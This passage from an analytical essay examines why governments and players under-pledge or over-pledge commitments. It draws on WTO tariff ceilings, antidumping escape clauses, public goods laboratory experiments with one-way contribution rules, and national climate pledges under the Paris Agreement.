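Jakubik and Piermartini attribute this restraint to the damage a tariff increase can do to a government's reputation. An increase below the ceiling is legal, but it may lead trading partners to doubt that the country still favours open trade. Their model assumes this damage and does not measure it, but they did find that governments were less likely to raise a tariff when more of their own exports went to the countries the increase would hurt. Publicity also seems to matter. The WTO periodically reviews each member's trade policy without ruling on whether the member has broken its commitments. Groppo and Piermartini's estimates imply that such a review lowers the odds of a tariff increase the following year by about a quarter, and by about half among G20 members.

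We cannot infer why ceilings are high from how rarely governments raise tariffs. A government would seldom use the room under its ceiling if it was saving that room for rare emergencies, or if it had never cared where the ceiling was. The timing of increases might help distinguish these explanations, but the evidence is mixed. Groppo and Piermartini found that governments were more likely to raise tariffs when growth was weak, which fits the idea that they keep room for bad times, but Lake and Linask found the opposite pattern in developing countries.

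All this evidence predates 2025, when the United States imposed tariffs of 10 per cent or more on goods from most countries, even though its ceilings average 3.4 per cent. A tight ceiling gives exporters little protection from a government willing to accept the consequences of exceeding it.

### Antidumping laws as another way out

If governments set high ceilings because ceilings are hard to raise, they should accept lower ones when they have another way to depart from their commitments. An escape clause lets them do so under stated conditions.

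In the simple model, a party that gains 1 for each unit it promises and pays 5 for each unit of shortfall promises 52, though it expects to want 70. Now suppose that an escape clause excuses a share e of its shortfalls, regardless of their size. The best promise then satisfies

F(c*) = b / (k × (1 − e))

If the escape clause excuses 60 per cent of shortfalls, the party promises 70. If it excuses 75 per cent, the party promises 88 and falls short four times out of five, though most of these shortfalls are excused. An escape clause can correct under-pledging, but one that is too easy to use leads to over-pledging. The calculation assumes that other parties value the promise as much as they would without the clause, which they may not if they expect frequent excuses.

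The most widely used escape clause in world trade is antidumping. Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value. If a government can show that dumped imports are injuring a domestic industry, it may charge an extra duty that takes the total above the ceiling. The government has to investigate first, the duty is temporary, and the exporting country can challenge it at the WTO.

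A government also needs a domestic procedure for these investigations, and some countries have none. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, used this difference to test whether an escape clause leads countries to promise more. A simple comparison could mislead, because a government that already planned to open its markets might pass an antidumping law to reassure its industries. They found that countries joining the WTO were indeed more likely to adopt one. Countries also choose whether to join, so those with WTO ceilings are not a random group. Their statistical model accounts for both this choice and the two-way influence between membership and antidumping laws. With these corrections, countries that had an antidumping mechanism were more likely to join the WTO, agreed to tighter tariff ceilings and charged lower tariffs.

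The result for ceilings is what we would expect if countries hedge. It is better evidence of hedging than the size of the gaps because it concerns how easily a country can get out of its promise. The result for tariffs is harder to interpret. If ceilings and tariffs both fall, the overhang may not shrink. Countries with antidumping laws may favour freer trade in ways that the corrections missed, or they may have replaced some ordinary tariffs with antidumping duties. Such corrections are also difficult because few things affect whether a country has an antidumping law without also affecting its tariff policy.

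Michael Moore and Maurizio Zanardi, cited in Kuenzel's *WTO Tariff Commitments and Temporary Protection*, found no evidence that using antidumping measures led developing countries to liberalise more. This seems to conflict with Kucik and Reinhardt's finding, but Kucik and Reinhardt studied whether a country had the option to use these measures, not whether it used them. A government may accept a lower ceiling because it could exceed it in an emergency, even if no emergency occurs.

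### Where protection goes when ceilings are tight

Beshkar and Bond later developed a model in which governments choose between slack below the ceiling and an escape clause. The choice depends on how hard it is to check whether a government that asks for relief is really under pressure. If checking is easy, the best agreement sets ceilings with no slack and provides flexibility only through trade remedies such as antidumping. The best agreement leaves slack if checking is hard, and governments then have less need of remedies.

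Kuenzel tested the prediction that countries use trade remedies more when their tariffs are close to the ceiling, using data on 30 WTO members from 1996 to 2014. Products with no gap between tariff and ceiling were nearly five times as likely to face a trade-remedy investigation the following year as products with a gap of more than 40 points. The link remained after he accounted for retaliation, economic conditions, lobbying and import competition. Marc Busch and Krzysztof Pelc had earlier asked when governments turn to a trade remedy instead of raising the ordinary tariff, but Kuenzel notes that they did not relate the size of the gap to how often countries use remedies.

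Trade remedies replace only a small part of the tariff increases that tight ceilings prevent. In Jakubik and Piermartini's data on products facing a rise in imports, governments started new antidumping actions on 0.27 per cent of products where the ceiling left no room to raise the tariff, and on 0.11 per cent of those where it left some. Governments raised the ordinary tariff on 4.3 per cent of the products with room. Jakubik and Piermartini conclude that ceilings make trade policy more predictable overall, despite the shift towards antidumping.

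That comparison leaves out other barriers, such as product standards, health rules and import licences. *Non-tariff Measures vs. Tariffs* (Kuenzel, 2024) studied these in 97 countries from 1996 to 2020. In any year, a product had a 10.2 per cent chance of facing at least one new measure. The chance was about 1 percentage point lower when the tariff was 30 points below its ceiling than when it was at the ceiling. The tariff level itself made no detectable difference. With other ways of controlling for differences between countries and products, the estimated drop ranges from about 0.2 to 1.2 points.

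An effect of 1 point would matter, because Jakubik and Piermartini's estimates imply that, under average conditions, a gap 30 points wider raises the chance of a tariff increase by only about 0.6 points. New non-tariff barriers could therefore outnumber the tariff increases that a tighter ceiling prevents. However, the samples differ, and a count doesn't show how much trade each barrier blocks. Many of the measures may also not be protectionist. The link was strongest for food safety and other health rules, technical standards and measures on exports. Export restrictions don't keep imports out, so governments may regulate products with small gaps more heavily for reasons other than protection.

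Still, the pattern gives some support to critics of escape clauses. According to Kucik's *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions* (2010), they argue that a country that seems to concede more may be replacing tariffs with barriers that are harder to see. If so, a low ceiling with many ways around it may be worth no more to an exporter than a high ceiling with few.

Antidumping is a reasonable substitute for a high ceiling because a government has to publish its grounds and other countries can contest them. These requirements keep governments from using the escape clause to excuse every shortfall, which would make the promise meaningless in the simple model. But the procedure takes money and legal expertise, so a small or poor country may find it cheaper to keep a high ceiling.

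## Laboratory experiments with pledges that cannot be lowered

Economists cannot tell from trade data what tariff ceilings governments would have chosen without Article XXVIII, but they can make a similar comparison in a laboratory. They randomly assign people to play the same game with or without a rule against lowering pledges, and see whether those under the rule pledge less.

### The public goods game

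Most of these experiments use the public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a fund that benefits the whole group. *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) uses a simple version in which four players each receive 100 tokens per round. Every token put into the fund pays half a token to each player, including the one who contributed it.

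Suppose the players contribute 60, 40, 20 and 0 tokens. The fund then holds 120 tokens and pays 60 to each player. The player who gave 60 kept 40 and ends the round with 100, while the one who gave nothing ends with 160. If all four had given everything, each would have ended with 200. But a player gets back only 0.5 for each token she contributes, so a selfish player gives nothing, whatever the others do.

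Real players usually start by giving about half of their tokens, then give less as the rounds go on. Many are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as others do and cut back when they find that others are giving less.

Under a no-weakening rule, no player may contribute less than in the previous round, so a player can't respond to others' low contributions by cutting her own. If she contributes 60 tokens and the other three players give nothing, she ends the round with 70 tokens instead of 100. She could limit her loss to those 30 tokens by stopping after one round if there were no rule, but the rule makes her keep giving at least 60, so she loses at least 150 tokens over five rounds if the others continue to give nothing.

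A contribution in this game is both a payment now and a promise about later payments. Players cannot start by contributing more than they promise, so there is no overhang to measure. The experiments test whether people commit less at first when they cannot lower their contributions later.

### Low starts under the one-way rule

*The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (Gallier and Sturm, 2020) tested the rule on 340 participants in 85 groups of four. Each group played a five-round game five times, and the minimum returned to zero before each new game. Some groups had no rule, some could not lower their contributions, and the rest had to raise them every round. The payoffs were more complex than in the example above. A selfish player did best by giving 15 tokens out of 100, and the group did best if everyone gave 90. The table shows contributions rescaled so that 0 is the selfish level and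 100 is the best level for the group.

| Rule | First round | Last round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| Contributions may not fall | 11.3 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| Contributions must rise | 10.1 | 30.3 | 20.3 |

The average first contribution was 52 tokens without a rule and 23 with either version of the rule. Contributions then fell in the groups without a rule and rose in the others, which were contributing slightly more by the last round. This did not make up for their low start. Over a whole game, the average group contributed 897 tokens without a rule, 635 when contributions could not fall and 604 when they had to rise.

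Standard theory predicts no such loss. A selfish player would give 15 tokens in every round with or without the rule against lowering contributions, and would give the same total if contributions had to rise. Gallier and Sturm attribute the low start to fear of exploitation. Under the rule, players who had given more than the rest of their group in one game gave 7 to 9 points less in the next game than players who had not, after allowing for what each player had given before. Without the rule, there was almost no difference. But bad experiences cannot be the whole explanation, because players seem to have anticipated the danger. In the very first game, before anyone had taken advantage of them, players under the rule opened at 21.7 on the scale, compared with 57.4 for players without a rule.

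Later experiments again found lower first-round contributions under the rule, but not the large reduction in total contributions. Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022), in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, repeated both treatments online with nine groups that had no rule and ten whose contributions could not fall. First-round contributions were 43.0 without the rule and 22.5 with it, but the averages over the whole game were 32.4 and 30.2. With so few groups, neither difference is statistically significant. Gallier and colleagues had 22 groups in each treatment and found a clear difference in the first round, 46.4 against 20.9, but the averages over the game, 31.5 and 28.7, were statistically indistinguishable. The evidence that the rule reduces total contributions therefore comes mainly from the sessions that Gallier and Sturm ran in 2019.

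A simulation by Gallier and colleagues suggests why the totals differ. Half of the simulated players never contribute and the other half are conditional cooperators. The rule leaves total contributions unchanged if the conditional cooperators start at 41 per cent of the level they would choose without it. If they start lower, the rule reduces the total. If they start higher, it raises the total because it stops contributions from declining. The students in the 2024 experiment started at 45 per cent of the level without the rule, close to that break-even point. Those in the 2019 sessions started at 23 per cent, measured from the selfish level. The comparison is rough because the 2019 payoffs were different, but it shows that a one-way rule has a benefit to weigh against the cautious start.

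### Minimums set by the group

Alt and colleagues looked for an addition to the rule that would make starting high safer. Before each game, every player proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest of the four proposals became the group's minimum. In some groups, nobody could give less than this minimum in the first round, while in others it was only a suggestion. In both cases, contributions could not fall from one round to the next.

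| Treatment | Groups | First round | Last round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 39 | 47.9 | 26.6 | 38.1 |
| One-way rule | 37 | 14.3 | 33.6 | 24.5 |
| One-way rule, non-binding minimum | 18 | 24.2 | 42.4 | 34.3 |
| One-way rule, binding minimum | 22 | 44.0 | 53.9 | 49.3 |

The first two rows combine the new sessions with 57 groups from 2019, so they are not independent evidence that the rule does harm. The more informative comparison is between the binding minimum and the one-way rule alone, where the binding minimum doubled average contributions. The binding minimum also did better than no rule, although that difference is only weakly significant.

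A binding minimum makes it safer to start high. If all four players give the selfish 15 tokens, each earns 189.5 in that round. If all four give 50, each earns 270. But if one player gives 50 while the others stay at 15, she earns 165, and the one-way rule commits her to giving at least 50 for the rest of the game. With a binding minimum, she can propose 50 without risking being the only one to give it. She has to give 50 only if the others all propose at least 50, in which case they have to give it too. If anyone proposes less, she can give less as well.

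By the same reasoning, a selfish player should propose 90, the best level for the group. The binding minimums averaged about 19 in the first game and about 40 from the third game on. A single low proposal is enough to keep a group's minimum low, and Alt and colleagues think players needed time to learn how to coordinate.

Groups with a non-binding minimum began just as well, averaging 48.6 in the first game, compared with 41.9 for groups with a binding minimum. By the fifth game, their average had fallen to about 30, while the average with a binding minimum had risen to 54.8. The decline started with players who gave less than the agreed minimum. Each such player lowered the group's agreed minimum in the next game by about 8 points. Other members also gave less on top of the minimum, mainly those who had kept to the agreement at first. In the last game, first-round contributions averaged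 8.9 points below the agreed minimum, so the groups were over-pledging. Over all five games, groups with a non-binding minimum still contributed about 10 points more than groups under the one-way rule alone. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only 18 groups the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The binding minimums were higher than the non-binding ones in the third and fourth games, as Downs and colleagues' theory of reciprocal treaties would predict. Players with a binding minimum also gave 11.8 points more than it required in the first round. This small overhang is not necessarily a hedge, because the least generous proposal set the minimum and players who had wanted a higher one could give more.

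### Smaller and more frequent steps

Gallier and Sturm review two older experiments, by Dorsey (1992) and by Kurzban and colleagues (2001). In both, players could revise their pledges continuously during a round, and only the pledge standing at the end counted. Contributions were higher when players could only raise their pledges than when they could also lower them. A player could pledge a little, wait to see whether others followed, and then pledge more. Each round started afresh, so a pledge that turned out badly had no lasting effect.

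Gallier and colleagues varied how often players could contribute separately from the rule, to test whether frequency made the difference. Their 368 students played for five rounds in groups of four. In half of the treatments, players could contribute once per round. In the others, they divided their 100 tokens over five decisions, so they could start small and add more.

| Treatment | Groups | First round | Last round | Average |
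|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, no rule | 22 | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| One decision, one-way rule | 22 | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Five decisions, no rule | 24 | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Five decisions, one-way rule | 24 | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

More frequent decisions roughly doubled contributions, with or without the rule. The rule again lowered contributions in the first round and raised them in the last, but made no significant difference overall.

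Players respond more strongly to being exploited than to exploiting others. In groups with one decision per round and no rule, those who had given more than their group cut their next contribution by 17.2 tokens on average, while those who had given less raised theirs by only 6.2. A player who gives 60 tokens at once therefore takes a considerable risk, both for herself and for later cooperation in the group. If she gives 12 first and nobody follows, she loses 6 tokens instead of the 30 she would lose by giving 60. Under the one-way rule, she would lose 30 over the whole game instead of 150. With five decisions, players' contributions also stayed much closer to those of their group, so fewer players had reason to feel exploited.

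Players who made five decisions per round could not take back tokens they had already given in that round. Contributions were therefore irreversible within each round even in the five-decision groups without the one-way rule, and these groups contributed more than any others in the experiment. This suggests that people are wary of irreversible contributions mainly when they have to make large ones before seeing what others do. Cooperation also grows in steps in Lockwood and Thomas's model. The experiment does not rule out that people simply give more when they are asked five times.

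### Pledges that are separate from contributions

The next two experiments separate what players promise from what they do, though neither has a no-weakening rule. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, 195 students played in groups of five. Each player had 20 chips, five cheap to contribute and fifteen expensive. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Each chip above 50 reduced the chance of this loss, which fell to zero if the group contributed all 100. Each group first chose a target, then each player announced a pledge, and then the players contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding.

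In three of the four treatments, players also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions or at the end. Pledges were higher in all three than in the treatment without grades. Contributions changed less, and the largest increase, 19 per cent when the grades came at the end, was not statistically significant. In every treatment, players on average pledged more than they contributed.

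Players graded one another on a six-point scale. When they graded before anyone had contributed, each additional chip pledged improved a player's grade by about a third of a point. When they graded at the end, after seeing the contributions, players who had pledged more got worse grades than others who had contributed the same amount. The grades did not affect earnings, so a player who broke a pledge lost only the approval of four anonymous students.

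Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, tested fines for broken pledges. Their 371 participants, in groups of three, chose how much to produce, and higher production raised everyone's risk of a disaster that wiped out earnings for the round. Participants pledged not to exceed a limit they chose for the next three rounds. In some groups, those who joined the agreement and then exceeded their limit paid a fine for every extra unit. They could avoid the fine by choosing a loose limit or by not joining.

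The average limit was higher than average production both with fines (26.3 and 24.0 units) and without them (25.4 and 23.6 units). The gap with fines resembles the overhang that the simple model predicts, but the gap without fines was nearly as large. Both gaps are approximate because the average limits cover only participants who joined. The share of pledges that were stricter than the participant's own earlier production was 33 per cent without fines, 19 per cent with fines, 16 per cent when participants rated one another instead, and 13 per cent with both fines and ratings. These differences fit the idea that people promise less when breaking a promise is penalised more heavily, but average pledges did not differ significantly between the treatments. Del Ponte and colleagues report a significant fall in ambition only for the ratings, and in one of their tests it was no longer significant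 after a correction for multiple comparisons.

At least 90 per cent of production decisions stayed within the pledged limits, with or without fines, yet production was no lower than in control groups that made no pledges. Downs and colleagues warned about this combination of high compliance and shallow promises.

### Fear of free-riders and doubt about one's own costs

The participants in the experiments with the one-way rule were mostly German students, who earned around €10 for about an hour. They played in groups of four identical players who could not talk to each other. Larger stakes might make people more cautious, while negotiation might build the trust these players lacked. Nobody could leave the game or break the rule, whereas a government can withdraw from a treaty. If withdrawal is possible, though at some loss, a high first promise is less risky than it was for these players.

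The games with the one-way rule also had no audience. A government or company that announces a strict promise may immediately win praise, votes or customers, which is the benefit b in the simple model. The students' only reward for a high first contribution was the chance that three strangers would follow. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how low governments and companies would start, especially if their audience cannot easily check what they do afterwards.

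A bigger difference from the hedging explanation is that the players knew their own costs. A token cost the same in the last round as in the first, and no player had to fear a recession or a change of government. But they did not know how much the others would give. The amount a conditional cooperator will want to give depends on what the others give, so this uncertainty has the same effect as not knowing her own future preferences. Her calculation is the same as in the two-period version of the simple model.

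The experiments therefore show that a no-weakening rule can cause low first commitments, at least among people who fear free-riders. They do not test whether the rule has the same effect on a party unsure of its own future. An experiment could test this by having a computer make the other players' contributions, announcing those contributions in advance, and changing each participant's costs at random after the first round. Any caution that remained under the no-weakening rule would then not be due to fear of free-riders.

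The two kinds of caution also call for different remedies. A company that would adopt strict safeguards if its competitors did the same is in the same position as the students, and a binding minimum for the whole industry would make it safer for that company to promise more. Such a minimum adds to the risk for a company that does not know what the safeguards will cost in three years. That company would be more willing to make a strict promise if it had an escape clause tied to its own circumstances. Antidumping laws seem to have served this purpose for tariff ceilings.

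## National climate pledges with padding, conditions and vague terms

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and is expected to submit a new one every five years. Each pledge is supposed to go beyond the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". But the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj points out in Imperial College London's *COP30* that there is currently no clear way to measure ambition.

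Enforcement is weak. Experts review countries' progress on their pledges, but Tørstad and Wiborg note that the targets are not legally binding and that the agreement's compliance committee cannot impose material sanctions. A country can also leave on a year's notice, as the United States did in January 2026.

Lawyers disagree about whether a country may weaken its pledge. Article 4.11 of the Paris Agreement lets a country adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". In 2017, when the first Trump administration was deciding whether to leave the agreement, some of its lawyers read this clause as ruling out a weaker target. Former American negotiators replied that it encourages stronger targets without forbidding weaker ones. The negotiators' reading seems better to me, because the drafters could easily have included a ban and did not. But the stricter reading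 still gave opponents of the agreement a reason to leave it altogether.

In practice, countries have weakened their pledges. Brazil's 2020 update kept its target of cutting emissions to 43 per cent below the 2005 level by 2030, but raised its estimate of 2005 emissions from about 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes. The same percentage cut therefore allowed about 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030 instead of 1.2 billion. Brazil faced criticism but no penalty under the agreement, and a new government restored the earlier level in 2023.

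The international penalty for falling short (k in the simple model) is therefore low, so the model predicts bold pledges. The penalty at home can be higher. In 2019, for example, the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions to 25 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020.

### Targets above expected emissions

A padded target, such as Russia's, allows at least as much pollution as existing policies would produce. In August 2025 President Vladimir Putin ordered the government to limit emissions in 2035 to 65–67 per cent of their 1990 level, after subtracting the carbon that forests absorb. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Decree Allowing Russia to Raise Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025), Russia emitted 3.1 billion tonnes in 1990 and 1.7 billion in 2021. The limit is therefore between 2.0 and 2.1 billion tonnes, so Russia could meet it while emitting about 22 per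 cent more than in 2021.

The Center for Global Sustainability at the University of Maryland estimates that Russia's target allows net emissions to rise 73–78 per cent above their 2023 level. That implies that net emissions in 2023 were about 38 per cent of the 1990 level, compared with 55 per cent in the figures for 2021. Russia cannot have cut its fuel use that much in two years, so most of the difference probably comes from new estimates of how much carbon its forests absorb. Such revisions can make a target that counts forests easier to meet without any change in policy.

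When Russia updated its 2030 target in November 2020, the new target allowed more emissions than the Russian government was projecting at the time, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Russian Federation*. Poor forecasting therefore does not explain the slack in the target. Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2025) concludes that Russia can meet both its 2030 and 2035 targets under current policies.

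Russia therefore knowingly left slack in its target, but probably not because it feared being unable to back out. Russian voters and courts have little power to punish the government for missing a climate target, and the agreement gives other countries no sanctions to use. A stricter target would also have brought Russia very little benefit, and in the model a tiny benefit from promising (b) has the same effect as a large penalty. A hedger would also have tightened its target substantially after seeing how far emissions were below it, but Russia's new target is only slightly stricter.

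India's targets look more like the result of caution and rapid technical change. India pledged that by 2030 half of its electricity capacity would be non-fossil and its emissions per unit of GDP would be 45 per cent below the 2005 level. NDTV's *Ahead of COP30, UN Warns World Still Off Track* reported in late 2025 that India had met the first goal five years early and was on course to beat the second. The second goal does not cap emissions. If India's economy is four times as large in 2030 as in 2005, its emissions can rise to 2.2 times their 2005 level and still meet the goal.

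Solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, according to the summary of the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) latest report reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That helps to explain why India met its original 40 per cent capacity target in 2021, nine years early. It is a weaker excuse for the cautious 50 per cent target India adopted in 2022, when fast solar growth was no longer a surprise. We would expect a government that hedges and can tighten later to set a cautious first target, then a stricter but still cautious one.

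Padding helps explain which countries are keeping their promises. Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the UNEP report, writes that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than current trends. Downs and colleagues warned about this pattern, in which a good record of compliance reflects easy promises.

But countries as a group do not seem to under-pledge. UNEP's 2025 assessment, as summarised in Japan Beyond Coal's *UN “Emissions Gap Report 2025”*, found that seven G20 members were likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets with existing policies, while nine were off track or uncertain. A statistical projection by Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery, cited by Tørstad and Wiborg, gave the median of 122 countries a 35 per cent chance of meeting its pledge. Cautious parties should fall short less than half the time. If governments had chosen their pledges as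 in the simple model, a 65 per cent chance of falling short would mean that k was only about 1.5 times b. Both assessments leave out policies that governments may still adopt, so they probably overstate the shortfall.

Global totals can hide padding. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. But where a target is weaker than current policy, its analysts use the emissions they expect under current policy instead. Suppose two countries are each heading for emissions of 100, and one sets a limit of 120 while the other sets a limit of 80. Their limits add up to 200, the same as their expected emissions, but Climate Action Tracker's method counts the first country at 100 and gives a total of 180. This is a sensible way to project warming, because a country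 with a loose limit will not necessarily emit that much. However, the 0.1°C difference reflects only the targets that are stricter than current policy and does not measure the padding in the others.

### China's 2035 target

In September 2025 President Xi Jinping announced that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10 per cent below their peak by 2035, while "striving to do better". It was China's first target for an absolute cut in all greenhouse gases. The target does not specify the year or level of the peak, so a higher peak would allow higher emissions in 2035.

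Defenders of the target say that China promises little and delivers more. China's record on renewable energy is good evidence for this. In 2020 it promised 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030, and it passed that figure in 2024. Its new goal is 3,600 gigawatts by 2035. It had about 1,400 at the end of 2024, so it needs to add 200 a year to reach the goal, and it added more than 350 in 2024.

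The emissions target also looks easy to beat. UNEP's 2025 report projected that China's emissions would probably peak around 2025 and then fall by up to 1.4 billion tonnes by 2030, according to Greentech Lead's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*. China emits between 15 and 16 billion tonnes a year, so a fall of 1.4 billion would be about 9 per cent, which could put China within the range of its 2035 target five years early. That figure is the optimistic end of the projection, and the comparison is rough because the target also counts carbon absorbed by forests.

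China's reputation for beating its targets depends partly on which targets one counts. At the end of 2024 it was well behind schedule on its five-year target for reducing carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP.

Of the national targets discussed here, China's fits the hedging explanation best. The government did not know how quickly heavy industry would shrink or electricity demand would grow, and the phrase "striving to do better" suggests that it regarded the figure as a minimum. But the same facts could also mean that it wanted to keep something back for later negotiations, or that it saw little to gain from a bolder number after the United States announced its withdrawal. Only China's internal projections could show what it expected to achieve.

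Under-pledging does harm even when a party later delivers more than it promised. Other countries and investors had to make their plans in 2025 using China's promise, and a country that might have matched a 20 per cent cut by China has less reason to do so after a pledge of 7–10 per cent.

### Pledges that depend on money or on other countries

A conditional pledge takes effect only if others act, pay or help. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) counted more than 120 countries whose Paris pledges explicitly depend on financial transfers or on stronger policies elsewhere. Poorer countries commonly ask for money and technical help, while the European Union offered in 2010 to raise its planned emissions cut from 20 to 30 per cent if other countries also acted.

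A condition does not always create slack. Suppose a government can afford to cut emissions by 15 per cent on its own and by 25 per cent with foreign money. If it pledges 15 per cent unconditionally and 25 per cent with support, it has described its position accurately. If it pledges only 5 per cent unconditionally, it has promised 10 percentage points less than it could deliver without support.

A country might lower its unconditional pledge so that donors pay for more of its cuts. If each percentage point equals 2 million tonnes and donors pay $20 for every tonne cut beyond the unconditional pledge, lowering that pledge from 15 to 5 per cent brings in an extra $400 million. Lorz and Thede offer a similar explanation for high tariff ceilings, in which a poor country uses the gap between its ceiling and its actual tariff to secure aid.

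The strategy may not work well on the public in donor countries. Aklin and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in large emitting countries. In one, participants read about a hypothetical foreign pledge and said how much their own country should cut emissions. A conditional pledge made no detectable difference, while an unconditional pledge slightly raised the cuts they wanted, but only if it went beyond what they had already favoured.

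In another experiment, participants chose which of two low- or middle-income countries should receive money and technology. They generally preferred countries with unconditional pledges. Conditions reduced support unless the country also had an ambitious unconditional pledge, which few such countries currently have. The third experiment asked people about their own country's pledge. Most wanted conditions only on the last part of an already ambitious pledge, even in middle-income countries that receive climate aid.

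These results do not show that governments attach conditions for some other reason, because finance ministers and negotiators decide on most transfers and may respond differently from the public. Aklin and colleagues suggest that conditions appeal more to a sense of fairness at home than to foreign audiences, so governments could also keep using them after they had failed abroad.

Bargaining for money explains most conditions in poorer countries' pledges better than fear of being locked in does. A government with that fear would want a condition tied to its own circumstances, such as a recession or a drought that cut its hydroelectric output. A condition on foreign finance does not release it from the unconditional part of the pledge. The EU's condition fits a different fear, of cutting emissions while others do not. It works like the binding group minimum in the laboratory games, because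 the EU has to make the larger cut only if others act too.

### Vague pledges and uncertain governments

Many pledges are hard to translate into tonnes of emissions. Tørstad and Wiborg cite a count in which only 32 of the initial Paris pledges set an absolute limit on emissions. Another 78 promised a cut relative to a "business as usual" forecast, 9 set targets relative to economic output, and 35 listed only policies and actions.

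A government that sets its target relative to its own forecast can pad the forecast. Suppose a country expects to emit 100 million tonnes but publishes a forecast of 130 million. A promised cut of 20 per cent from that forecast gives a limit of 104 million, so the country can meet its target without doing anything. Governments had a similar opportunity in the Uruguay Round, when they calculated the tariff equivalents of their own farm quotas.

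Tørstad and Wiborg distinguish between two causes of vague pledges. Some governments lack the data or staff to work out what they can achieve (structural uncertainty). Others know roughly what they can achieve but are vague on purpose (strategic ambiguity).

In their model, a government first chooses a pledge, p, without knowing the cut, q, that it will eventually make. Its loss depends on the difference between the two:

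loss = u(q − p) if it beats the pledge, and Ω × u(q − p) if it falls short

Here u grows with the size of the difference in either direction, and Ω measures how much worse a shortfall is than an equal surplus. Ω has the same role as k relative to b in the simple model, so greater uncertainty lowers the pledge if Ω is above 1 and raises it if Ω is below 1.

After choosing its pledge, a government can make the wording deliberately vague so that larger cuts look possible. For example, a government that expects to cut 10 per cent might announce "10 to 20 per cent, depending on support". This can attract money or encourage other countries, but too many qualifications make the pledge less believable.

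To test the model, Tørstad and Wiborg coded 20 features of each initial pledge, including the gases it covers, the type of target and whether it has conditions. Syria, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had some of the vaguest pledges, and Norway, Canada, Japan and the EU countries had very precise ones. The researchers measured each country's ambition by how much the world would warm if every country were as ambitious, and the results ranged from 1.2°C to more than 5.1°C.

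Vaguer pledges tended to be less ambitious among the 148 countries in the main analysis, but the relationship was weak. The researchers combined the 20 features into a vagueness index in three ways and ran two regressions for each. All six estimates linked vagueness to lower ambition, but only one was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. In that regression, an extra point on the index was associated with a pledge about 0.07°C less ambitious.

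The difference between democracies and autocracies was clearer. On the same index, an extra point of vagueness was associated with a pledge about 0.18°C less ambitious in a country with the highest possible democracy score. In a country with the lowest score, it was associated with a pledge 0.03°C more ambitious, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The difference between political systems was also significant on the other two indices. In the published version of their paper, Tørstad and Wiborg say the effect occurs mainly in democracies, where voters, courts and campaign groups can punish a government that misses its target.

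They also asked 766 people in five democracies to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. Raising the chance that an agreement would meet its target from 20 to 50 per cent increased support by 25 per cent, while raising the target from a 20 to a 40 per cent cut increased it by only 6 per cent. Part of this difference would arise even if people had no special dislike of broken promises, because the higher chance of success multiplies the expected cut by 2.5 and the higher target only doubles it. But that alone would not make the first effect four times as large.

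The finding on democracies is some evidence that fear of falling short lowers pledges. It does not directly show under-pledging, because the measure of ambition does not compare a pledge with what the government expected to do. Two governments that make the same small pledge get the same score, even if one intends to do much more than it promised. The finding also can't isolate the effect of irreversibility, because the Paris rules on weakening a pledge are the same for every country.

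Poor information probably explains most of the vagueness. Vague pledges look slightly less bold than precise ones, whereas they should look bolder if governments were vague mainly to claim more than they intended to do. In democracies, fear of missing a target also seems to contribute. Some governments respond to uncertainty by delaying their pledges. A comment listed on the website of *The Pulling Power of Paris*, a research project at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, argues that countries that submitted their latest pledges late were often trying to make them more credible.

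### Bold pledges and expert judgement

David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg surveyed 829 climate negotiators and scientists about national pledges, in a study published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2022. These experts judged the bolder pledges more credible. If caution were the main reason for modest pledges, we might expect the modest ones to be the most believable.

This does not rule out hedging, because countries differ in how far they can cut emissions. Suppose one country could cut emissions by 50 per cent and pledges 45, while another could cut them by 10 per cent and pledges 12. The first pledge is bolder and more credible, although only the first country has held something back. To test for hedging, we would need to compare each country's pledge with what that country could achieve.

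The result may also depend on how one measures ambition. Tørstad and Wiborg cite work by Victor and colleagues from the same year as showing a trade-off between ambition and compliance when ambition is measured by the warming a pledge implies. Experts can rate a pledge as ambitious even though it implies a lot of warming, or the reverse.

Experts can also rate a bold pledge too generously before anyone has acted on it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory game, the student players gave better grades to those who pledged more, but only until they saw what each player contributed. Climate negotiators know far more about the countries they rate than those students knew about each other, but in 2022 they too were judging promises that were not due for another eight years.

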